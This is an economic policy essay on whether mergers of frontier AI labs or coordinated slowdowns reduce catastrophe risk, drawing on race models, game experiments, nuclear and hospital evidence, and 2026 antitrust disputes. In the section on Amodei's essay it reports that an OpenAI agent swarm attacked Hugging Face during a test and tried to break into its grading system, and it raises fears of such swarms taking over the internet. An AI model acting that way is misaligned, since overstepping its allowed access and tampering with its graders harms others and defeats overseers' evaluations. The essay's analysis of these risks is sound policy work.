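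The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is closer to a merger because total resources are fixed and fewer firms share them. The result still favours consolidation, but this time because the merged firm puts a smaller share of its resources into speed.

Gan's main case also assumes that each lab's danger shrinks as labs are added, so that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same. He also tested the alternative, in which every lab brings a fixed amount of danger, and total danger still rose with every lab he added, from one to five. Under that assumption, going from three labs to two lowers the hurdle only from 8.3 to 7.5 per cent, but it also leaves the industry with one fewer place where a catastrophe could start. A merged company that kept developing both model families would lose part of that second benefit.

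### What the models leave out

Gan fixes the share of compute for safety at 5 per cent because customers bring in nothing during the takeoff period, so a lab free to choose would move all the compute that serves them into safety research. The 5 per cent is close to the rough estimate of 4 per cent for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. When Gan raised the share to 25 per cent for all three labs, the probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 53.6 per cent, about as much as when Gan removed one lab. It would have fallen further, but the labs used the extra safety to race faster and put 75 per cent of their compute into research. A merger that left each remaining lab better able to pay for safety could therefore help, although the labs would use some of the extra safety to race faster.

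The model also leaves out prices. A merged lab that charged more would earn more from each unit of compute it sold to customers, which would give it a reason to sell compute rather than use it for research. But it would also have more money to buy compute, and the model can't show which effect would be larger. It also leaves out what customers would lose from higher prices or from waiting 69 months for capabilities that could have arrived in 18. Neither Gan nor Armstrong and colleagues count the danger of one company controlling the most powerful technology, which is an important omission because their models favour a single developer.

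Foreign labs could cancel most of the benefit of a domestic merger. Suppose two Chinese developers are full competitors of three American ones. If two of the American labs merge, *N* falls from five to four, and Gan's scenario gives 81 per cent for both values of *N*. If the Chinese developers are too far behind to win, *N* falls from three to two and the benefit is much larger.

Gan's model also assumes identical labs that each choose one speed for the whole race, whereas real labs differ and can respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader pauses until safety research catches up. In between, either outcome is possible, so two industries with the same number of labs and the same technology could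 carry very different risks. Holding back is harder if firms can hide their progress, because one can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Mergers could make progress harder to hide, since a lab can watch one rival more easily than five.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds a way to slow the race without changing the number of labs. If every lab publishes each capability discovery immediately, they all work from the same frontier. A lab that speeds up then speeds up its rivals equally and gains no lead, so the contest disappears. Its research also changes the total danger in the same proportion as everyone's arrival date, so it weighs danger against reward exactly as the industry would if it acted together. The hurdle falls to *r*, and the labs slow to the pace that a common rule would set.

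Publishing a finished model's parameters slows the race much less than publishing discoveries does, because competitors can run the model without knowing how to build the next one. Gan names three other practical limits. A delay in publishing gives the lab a temporary head start, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what American labs publish. The racing model also defines catastrophe as loss of control, so it leaves out people who would use published discoveries to do harm. If a discovery makes cyberattacks easier, that harm could outweigh the benefit of a slower race.

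The result is still relevant to consolidation. If two labs that publish much of their research merged and became more secretive, the remaining labs would have more to gain from a private lead. The fall in *N* would make the industry more cautious, but the added secrecy would work against that effect.

### Races with people and with language models

Race models assume that players calculate their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Pairs of participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round of a game adapted from *To regulate or not* (2019). In the 2019 game, developers who ignore safety save money and move faster but carry a private risk.

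A Safe choice moved the player forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. In each round, a player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a player who chose Safe earned 1 and 0.6. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were level. The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

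The researchers preregistered a prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. A separate measure of each person's attitude to risk did not predict their choices either.

The first result is less surprising given the rules, which strongly tempt players to get slightly ahead even when the maximum risk is severe. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who always chooses Unsafe collects about 122 points but has only a one in ten chance of keeping them if the maximum risk is 90 per cent. Choosing Unsafe just once is enough to win, carries only a 10 per cent risk and is worth about 99 points on average.

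Across 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs, the opponent's last choice did predict what a player would do next. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just done so. Being a step ahead lowered the odds by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker than for copying. The effect is statistically significant only when the analysis also includes the player's first choice, and it disappears for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The researchers looked for both effects only after their registered predictions had failed.

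If labs copy each other's shortcuts, more rivals should mean more shortcuts to copy. Suppose each rival has an independent 30 per cent chance of cutting corners in a given period. A lab with one rival sees a shortcut 30 per cent of the time, while a lab with three rivals sees at least one 66 per cent of the time. The experiment couldn't test this because every race had two players. Players who chose Unsafe also endangered only their own winnings, so the experiment lacked the shared danger that drives much of Gan's result.

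In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race and added versions with three, four and five players. In the first five rounds of the two-player version, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent, Claude Opus 5 33 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 per cent. Three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

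The number of players had no steady effect:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, Unsafe choices (%) | 16.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe choices (%) | 83.7 | 87.0 | 84.0 |

These figures come from 180 races and 6,120 decisions. They are weak evidence against an effect of competition, because adding a player also changed the payoffs in each round and the length of the instructions.

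It is also doubtful that the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and correctly worked out expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. The models that played the races were different and mostly newer, so they may have done better. But their choices depended heavily on wording. Telling a model that the executive it represented liked rather than disliked risk raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any difference between three players and five.

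## Nuclear plants and hospitals: whether consolidated owners are safer

Nuclear power and hospital care provide more direct evidence of how changes in an industry's ownership affect safety than race models and experimental games, which can't show what real companies do. In both industries, public bodies recorded accidents or deaths while ownership and competition changed. The changes affected some plants and hospitals more than others, so economists can use the less affected ones as a comparison group.

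### How a few companies came to run America's reactors

Until the late 1990s, utilities owned every commercial reactor in the United States, and most of these utilities had only one or two. A state commission set each utility's prices to cover its costs plus a return on its investment. Many states then opened electricity generation to competition and encouraged utilities to sell their power plants. Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the country's 103 reactors passed to independent producers that sell electricity at market prices.

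Ownership became more concentrated at the same time. In the mid-1990s, the average reactor's operator ran fewer than three other reactors. By 2009 the average was more than six, and Entergy, Exelon and NextEra together had about a third of US nuclear capacity.

Buying reactors gave these companies little control over the price of electricity, because nuclear plants supply only about a fifth of it and compete with coal and gas. A merger of two leading AI labs, by contrast, would remove one of their customers' few alternatives.

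### Fewer days out of service

Reactors ran much more of the time after they were sold. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared them with the reactors that utilities kept, using 40 years of monthly records and allowing for lasting differences between reactors and for industry-wide changes. A sale raised a reactor's output by about 10 percentage points of its design capacity. A reactor that had run at 80 per cent would run at 90 and produce 12.5 per cent more electricity. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) repeated the analysis with more years of data and confirmed the gain.

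Some of the sold reactors had been doing badly just before the sales, so part of the improvement might have happened anyway. When Davis and Wolfram left out the long shutdowns of 1996 to 1998, their estimate fell somewhat but remained large.

They also tried to separate the effect of new incentives from the effect of size. They could do this because some utilities merged while their prices were still regulated, and Entergy kept regulated reactors alongside those it bought. Each additional reactor a company ran raised output at its other reactors by about 0.48 percentage points, so the average increase of three or four reactors would explain less than 2 of the 10 points. In the main comparison, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Most of the gain came from moving reactors to owners who kept the extra profit.

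Specialised skill is one of two likely mechanisms, both of which could apply to safety as well as output. A reactor needs refuelling about every 18 months, so a utility with a single reactor may rely on contractors, while a company with ten can keep its own experienced crew busy. When a generator at one of its plants needed repair, Entergy flew in an expert and his tools from another plant on its corporate jet.

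An owner also loses profit whenever a plant stops. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a plant with two 1,000-megawatt reactors earns $120,000 an hour and spends about $14,000 on fuel, so a week's shutdown costs its owner roughly $18 million. A regulated utility could replace the missing power from a more expensive plant and pass much of the cost on to its customers.

### What happened to safety

The new owners also had a reason to cut corners, since they kept whatever they saved on maintenance. Hausman tested whether they did. The comparison was again between sold reactors and those that utilities kept. The work appeared in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013) and became the journal article *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014).

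Hausman used five measures from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator. One is the number of initiating events, which are sudden shutdowns or other unplanned changes in power. Plants can't easily hide these because the grid meters their output. The others are fires, serious enforcement actions, and the total and average radiation that workers received. A reactor that runs for more days has more chances to malfunction, so Hausman also estimated the change in these measures at a given level of output.

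| Measure | Change after sale (%) | Change at a given level of output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | −17 | −28 |
| Fires | −46 | −54 |
| Serious enforcement actions | −35 | −42 |
| Workers' total radiation exposure | −25 | −93 |
| Workers' average radiation exposure | −18 | −69 |

None of the changes in the first column is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. At a given level of output, the falls in initiating events and enforcement actions are significant, but the radiation figures are too imprecise to support a conclusion. Accidents are rare. The average reactor had 0.07 fires a year, or about seven across the industry, so a few more or fewer could change the estimate considerably.

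Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. The effect was no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a comment in the same journal. The more cautious conclusion is that the sales didn't make the plants noticeably less safe, and may have made them safer.

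The evidence that size itself improved safety is weaker still. Hausman tested whether reactors had fewer incidents when their parent company owned more of them, and generally found no effect. France's experience is a reason not to expect too much from a single owner. One national company ran the country's reactors, nearly all of the same design, and early research credited this arrangement with making them more reliable than American ones. But according to Benson's *Unbundling the Atom* (2019), reactors were available to run 92 per cent of the time in the United States and 73 per cent in France between 2009 and 2018.

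### English hospitals under two price systems

In English hospitals, by contrast, more competition saved lives. Before 2006, local public agencies chose hospitals and bargained with them over prices and numbers of patients. A reform then required that patients have a choice of five hospitals and replaced the bargaining with regulated prices, as NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains. After that, a hospital could attract more patients only by being better, closer or quicker.

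Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, used the reform as an experiment. The reform should have put more pressure on hospitals in cities, where patients could choose among several, than on those in remote towns, where patients had little real choice. Gaynor and colleagues compared how the two groups changed, using data on 162 hospitals that each discharged about 68,000 patients a year, and measured local competition by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for planned treatment.

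After the reform, patients in more competitive areas were less likely to die and left hospital sooner, and their treatment cost no more. Hospitals with a 10 per cent lower concentration index had a death rate after heart attacks about 3 per cent lower. Heart attack patients seldom choose their hospital, since an ambulance usually takes them to a nearby one, so their lower death rate suggests that hospitals competing for planned operations improved their care in general.

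When prices are fixed, a hospital can recover spending on quality by attracting more patients. Suppose a hospital receives £5,000 for an operation that costs it £4,000, and better nursing would add £100 per patient. For its current 1,000 patients, the nursing would cost £100,000. Each extra patient would bring in £900 after costs, so the hospital would need 112 more patients to recover the money. It might attract them if it had four rivals nearby, but with no rivals it would have almost nobody to attract.

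When hospitals bargain over price and buyers can't see the quality of nursing, a hospital can win a contract by spending less on nursing and offering a lower price. The English system worked much like this in the 1990s. The government didn't publish death rates for individual hospitals until 1999, so buyers could compare prices much more easily than quality. *Competition and Quality*, by Burgess, Gossage and Propper, found that more competition in that period was associated with higher death rates after heart attacks.

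### American hospitals after a change of owner

*Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) compared 246 US hospitals that changed owners between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 that didn't, using data from 2007 to 2016.

After an acquisition, patients' ratings of their care fell by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move a hospital from the 50th percentile to the 41st. The death rate within 30 days changed by −0.03 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.14, so an increase of more than about 14 deaths per 10,000 patients is unlikely. Readmissions also hardly changed. The acquired hospitals followed recommended clinical steps more often, but they had begun to improve before the acquisitions, so the change of owner may not be the cause.

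This result is compatible with the English one because Beaulieu and colleagues measured the effect of a new owner, whether or not the buyer had competed with the hospital, while Gaynor and colleagues measured the effect of local competition. Together, the studies suggest that a larger owner doesn't by itself bring better care, and that losing a nearby rival can increase deaths when prices are fixed.

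### The conditions that decide the result

Four differences between the cases help explain why competition or consolidation improved safety in some and not in others.

| Case | Who enforces safety | Prices | Can buyers judge quality? | Who pays for a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors after sale | NRC, which can close a plant | Set by the market | Not needed, since electricity is all alike | Owner, through lost output; the public in a disaster | Safety the same or better |
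| English hospitals, 1990s | Government | Negotiated | Hardly | Mainly patients | More competition, more deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Government | Fixed | Partly | Mainly patients | More competition, fewer deaths |
| US hospitals after acquisition | Government | Fixed for Medicare, negotiated with private insurers | Partly | Mainly patients | Lower ratings, deaths unchanged |

**Regulation.** Safety is profitable for nuclear plant owners because the NRC can close unsafe plants. Hausman says the result depends heavily on a strong regulator and might not hold under weaker rules. Between 1996 and 1998, ten reactors were out of service for a year or more, several of them after NRC inspectors found dozens of problems. At the prices used above, shutting down one reactor for a year would cost more than $400 million. Stricter review before a plant opens may also help. *Uranium Triangle*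 (2022) found fewer reportable safety events at reactors that had longer operating licence reviews.

Unlike nuclear plants, frontier AI labs don't need a safety licence under US law, either to train a model or to release one. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 showed that a lab can lose sales over safety, but the department used export rules, and a lab can't easily tell which precautions would prevent another such order. A merger wouldn't create a regulator, so on this condition AI looks unlikely to repeat the nuclear result.

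Labs set their own prices, which makes them more like the English hospitals of the 1990s. A lab that spends less on precautions can charge less or put the compute into a better model, and customers may not notice. This favours consolidation, because a merged lab would be under less pressure to save money in ways that customers can't see. The comparison isn't exact, because closed models usually keep their launch price until the next release, and until then their makers compete mainly on quality, as English hospitals did after 2006.

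The English result after 2006 is the better guide for errors that customers notice, such as faulty code, so a merger would probably make models less reliable than they would be without it. The improvement from competition could also reach people who never compare models, as it reached heart attack patients, because a lab often sells the same model to everyone.

Competition gives labs little reward for preventing harms that customers can't see, such as misuse by strangers. Similarly, Hausman warns that a profit-seeking nuclear plant owner might neglect spent fuel storage and site security unless the NRC enforced the rules, because they do little to keep the reactor running.

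US law makes reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, as it stood in 2010, each plant needed $375 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, every company had to pay up to about $112 million for each of its reactors. With 104 reactors, that made a pool of nearly $12 billion, and the federal government covered anything above it. When Dubin and Rothwell examined the act in *Preparing for the Improbable* (1987), the industry's limit was about $660 million.

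The pool gives large owners more reason than small ones to care about safety at other companies' plants. If one of those plants had a serious accident, an owner of one reactor would pay up to $112 million and an owner of 17 would pay up to $1.9 billion. Consolidation in AI would have a similar but weaker effect. A merged lab would suffer more from the loss of trust after any lab's accident, but it would have no legal duty to contribute to the damages. People outside the industry would still bear most of the harm done to them. This condition therefore favours consolidation only for accidents that cost the labs a lot of money.

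Reactor owners have also cooperated on safety without merging. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they realised that an accident at one plant could close them all, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects reactors and spreads good practice.

Hausman warns that the owner of a plant facing closure might skip repairs, since there is little future profit to protect. A lab running out of money would have the same reason to rush a release, so selling it to a healthier competitor could improve safety even if a merger of two profitable labs wouldn't.

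### Disasters too rare to measure

Neither industry's record can show how ownership affects a harm that no company has yet experienced. Meltdowns have happened, but there are far too few American data to show how ownership affects their risk. Suppose the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Over ten years, the 48 sold reactors would have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one. If the new owners had doubled the risk, the chance would still be 91 per cent, so a decade without a meltdown is almost no evidence that the risk didn't double.

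Hausman avoids this problem by assuming that plants with fewer small incidents are also less likely to have a disaster. This is reasonable for reactors because engineers have studied real accidents. The NRC's list of initiating events includes a loss of feedwater and a relief valve that sticks open, both of which were part of the accident at Three Mile Island.

AI developers have no comparable accident to study. Nobody knows which smaller incidents, if any, would come before a lab lost control of a very capable system. A merged lab could report fewer errors, outages and data leaks every year while its risk of losing control grew.

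## The 2026 plans to slow AI development together and the antitrust suit against them

Reactor owners cooperated on safety without merging. In September 2026 the leading AI labs began trying to do the same, but their plan also covered how fast each company develops its product.

At the World Economic Forum in January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from that exchange.

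### Amodei's essay and the subscribers' suit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the labs to slow down for two reasons. The first was that labs had begun using AI to build the next generation of AI, and progress had been much faster since the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

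His plan has three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it kept its promises. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the speed of AI progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided the labs use it for safety work.

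Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. Amodei expected the agreement among labs to raise antitrust problems and asked the US government to mediate the discussions or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for some of them, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported the essay the same day. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Yildirim's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for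 Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September in a federal court in northern California (TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026)). They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes the subscriptions worth less.

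According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to competitors setting rules themselves, but not to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for rules. They argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

That argument has a strong precedent. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that forbade members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition is harmful.

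The plaintiffs' harder task is to prove that there was an agreement. Competitors may legally act alike if each decides for itself, and supporting an essay that calls for limits is not the same as agreeing on a speed, a date or an amount of compute. On 28 September OpenAI held back its Astra 6.1 model because it failed the company's own safety tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). If OpenAI made that decision alone, it did not break antitrust law, even if subscribers wanted the model.

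The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers were harmed, which requires estimating how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. Antitrust class actions usually take years, so in 2026 and 2027 the suit will probably mainly affect what the companies' lawyers let them discuss.

### The White House Accord and the request for an exemption

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

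The accord does not limit how fast a company may develop models or whether it may release them. It has no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and said a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Musk compared the accord to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than each grading only its own.

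A president's signature doesn't exempt companies from the Sherman Act. In July, senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt some cooperation on AI safety. The companies have since asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. This exemption would be much broader than the waiver for safety conversations that Amodei proposed in September.

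In its "moat-digging" reply, the administration accused the labs of trying to keep competitors out. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had already said that he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. But Attorney General Todd Blanche said he would consult the rest of the administration before taking a position. Senate Majority Leader John Thune warned that passing any AI bill soon would be difficult.

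By November Amodei was concentrating on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. States could set stricter rules, and a company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. A law avoids most of the antitrust problem, because each lab would be obeying it instead of keeping a promise to its rivals. But Congress and the president would have to enact it, and so far they have preferred self-regulation.

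### How an agreement on speed resembles a merger

When two labs merge, they stop competing with each other entirely, including on price, quality, release dates and safety. Labs that agree only on speed still compete on the rest. Such an agreement would not cause the 6.25 per cent price rise in the simulated merger, because a lab that raised its prices would still lose customers to rivals.

Customers could nevertheless lose more from the agreement than from the merger. If prices at constant quality halve every year and an agreement delays all of that progress by three months, customers pay 19 per cent more for the same quality. This is an upper estimate, because prices fall partly because of cheaper chips and smaller models, which a limit on the strongest models would not necessarily slow. If the agreement delayed only half of that progress, customers would pay about 9 per cent more.

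Regular meetings could also weaken price competition. A lab that knew no competitor would release anything for three months could safely postpone a price cut. Companies that meet to discuss safety would therefore need to avoid discussing release dates and prices, which is hard if the subject is the pace of development.

An agreement is easier to reverse than a merger, because the labs would keep separate staff, models and customers and could end the agreement once the danger had passed. It is also easier to break, since each lab gains by moving a little faster than it promised.

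### Shared tests, a limit on research and limits on release

Shared safety tests would have the least effect on prices. If a good set of tests costs $40 million to develop, four labs can pay $10 million each. This is a fixed cost, so sharing it doesn't change the most profitable price of a token. Customers would wait longer for new models only if the shared tests took longer than the labs' own.

The effect on safety depends on whether the labs pool their tests or replace them with a single shared set. Suppose each lab's tests have an independent 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If all four labs run all four sets of tests, they miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If they agree on a single set, the chance is 30 per cent, and every lab misses the same thing. Publishing the results would also help customers recognise the more careful labs. But if customers learned only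 that a model had passed, a lab would gain nothing by doing better than the pass mark.

A shared limit on capability research could make AI cheaper at first by freeing compute to serve customers. If a lab uses 60 per cent of its compute for research and 30 per cent to serve customers, moving a tenth of the research compute to customers raises what it can sell by a fifth. In the earlier example of a shortage, that would take labs A and B from 800 units each to 960 and lower their price from $11.25 to $10.25. A merged company would lower its price only to $10.625 and leave some capacity unused. In either case, customers would wait longer for better models.

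The limit would improve safety most if racing is as dangerous as in Gan's scenario, where a common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. But the gain depends on who joins. If the leaders slow to half speed, a competitor six months behind that continues at full speed catches up within a year. Customers would then have more choice and lower prices, but the agreement would no longer control the pace of the strongest models. The leaders would want the competitor to join, and if it refused, they might ask the government to force it.

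Limits on who may release a model would reduce access and raise prices the most. If an industry body stopped B from releasing its model, A could charge the bank in the earlier example up to $60,000 a year instead of $40,000, just as if it had bought B. If the labs chose who could release, they would have a financial reason to exclude competitors, and an antitrust court would probably treat the rule harshly.

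A ban on release would mainly protect against misuse by customers. It would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, which happened during a test, before any customer was involved. Musk's idea of continuing research while withholding the results has the same weakness. It would also let the labs use their best models to speed up their own research while customers and smaller companies worked with older ones, a larger version of the problem that Project Glasswing raised.

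### When two labs can hold back together

An exemption would let labs make an agreement but not force them to keep it. In their paper on cooperation, published twelve days after Amodei's essay, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two labs that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the labs can develop AI. Once the leading lab gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both labs' profits.

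In the simplest version, four numbers decide the outcome:

- α is the yearly rate at which a lab's profit grows when it develops at full speed.
- β is the rate at which that profit shrinks when its rival does the same.
- *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the labs' full speed.
- λ is the yearly rate of disaster while the leading lab is ahead of safety research.

If the two labs start level with each other and with safety research, they race when λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β) and can keep pace with safety research when λ is above (1 − *g*)α. Between those two values, they may do either.

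Suppose α is 60 per cent, β is 40 per cent and safety research moves at half speed. The two cutoffs are then 10 and 30 per cent a year. Profits grow at 20 per cent a year if both labs race and at 10 per cent if both keep pace with safety research. If the danger is 8 per cent a year, both labs prefer to race, because that is less than the 10 points of growth racing adds. A promise to hold back would not last, because a lab that broke it would earn at least as much as if both had raced.

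If the danger is 20 per cent a year, both labs would be better off if both slowed down. But a lab that slows down while its rival races gives up 30 points of growth to avoid 20 points of danger, so each slows down only if it expects the other to. If the danger is above 30 per cent, the leading lab gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing.

An exemption is therefore most useful in the middle range, where the labs want to hold back but need to know what the others will do. Public statements of support alone could change what each lab expects of the others, which is why Amodei can see them as a safety measure and the plaintiffs can see them as an illegal agreement. A merger would also help in this range, because a single owner that developed both labs' models together would hold back whenever the danger was above 10 per cent. But the labs could get the same result from an agreement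 and still compete on price.

Neither would help if the danger were 8 per cent. The labs count only their own lost profits, so they would accept a yearly risk of disaster that most other people would find intolerable. Only an outside rule could slow them down. Faster safety research would also help. If it moved at three-quarters of the labs' full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 5 and 15 per cent, because the labs would give up less growth by keeping pace with it.

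### Hidden progress

A lab that kept its progress secret could break a promise to slow down without its rival noticing. If it raced for six months while its rival kept pace with safety research, it would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. The rival could then start racing too, but would never close the gap.

The table continues the example and assumes that the labs discount future profits at 25 per cent a year. The last column gives the longest time labs could hide their progress without making cheating profitable, calculated with Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

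| Danger per year | Labs that see each other's progress | Longest delay before progress becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Race | No joint slowdown at any delay |
| 11% | Race or hold back | 4 months |
| 12% | Race or hold back | 8 months |
| 20% | Race or hold back | 3.6 years |
| 35% | Can hold back | Any delay |

With these numbers, secrecy matters most when the danger is only just high enough for the labs to want to slow down. Anthropic used Mythos Preview privately for several weeks, which would not have been long enough to undo an agreement in any of the rows where one is possible. A lab that kept a research breakthrough secret for a year could undo the agreement in two of those rows.

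The effect of an agreement also depends on how far the labs are ahead of safety research when it begins. If they are ahead, their existing models remain dangerous during a pause. If they are too far ahead, the losses from waiting for safety research to catch up outweigh the benefits, and the leader keeps racing. An agreement that would work this year might therefore fail two years later, when the danger is greater.

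### When a lab can't tell whether its rival has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two labs that stop for good instead of slowing down. The danger comes only from developing stronger technology, so it ends once both have stopped. If each lab can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a lab that stops there knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too.

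If news that one lab has stopped takes time to reach the other, the lab that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both labs may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that this can't happen if the average delay is at most (λ − α + β)/(*r*α), where *r* is the discount rate. In their main example, λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and *r* is 0.1, which gives a limit of 15 years if these are yearly rates. Competitors would surely notice sooner, so slow news alone seems unlikely to keep the labs racing.

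Distrust is a greater threat. Suppose each lab thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop, and the other numbers stay the same. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, the labs can still agree to stop on a fixed date. If it takes between 7 months and 2.3 years, they always race until disaster. If it takes less than 7 months, a lab becomes willing to stop first.

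Better monitoring can at first make labs less likely to stop, before further improvements make them more likely to. When news of whether a rival has stopped arrives very slowly, waiting for proof means racing through years of danger, so stopping on the agreed date is safer. When the news arrives somewhat faster, each lab prefers to wait for proof, and neither stops. This problem disappears if each lab thinks its rival is more than about 12 per cent likely to stop.

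Amodei's evaluators could help with both secrecy and distrust, since they could report what a lab is developing before it releases anything. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that a company would find it hard to manipulate mandatory risk reports. Evaluators can't reveal the plans of a lab that doesn't admit them. To an American lab, a Chinese competitor close to the frontier would look much like the rival that never stops.

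### Would safety rules keep new companies out?

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI developer, calls the large labs' proposal "a cartel by another name". He objects that the companies that already dominate the market would write the safety standards for everyone else. Ferguson similarly argues that the labs are asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from competition.

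Compliance costs could cause this. Suppose audits, evaluators and reports cost every developer $50 million a year. Anthropic could afford that, since it is less than 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, but a new company that takes in $100 million a year could not, since it would have to spend half its revenue.

Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that OpenAI supports, would require outside audits only of the top labs. Such an exemption answers much of the objection to shared tests and audits, but it works less well for a limit on the speed of development. Exempt companies could catch up during the slowdown, and the limit would stop working as they reached the frontier. Covering them too would help to keep them behind. Gomez's objection is therefore stronger against limits on research and release than against testing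 rules that apply only to the largest labs.

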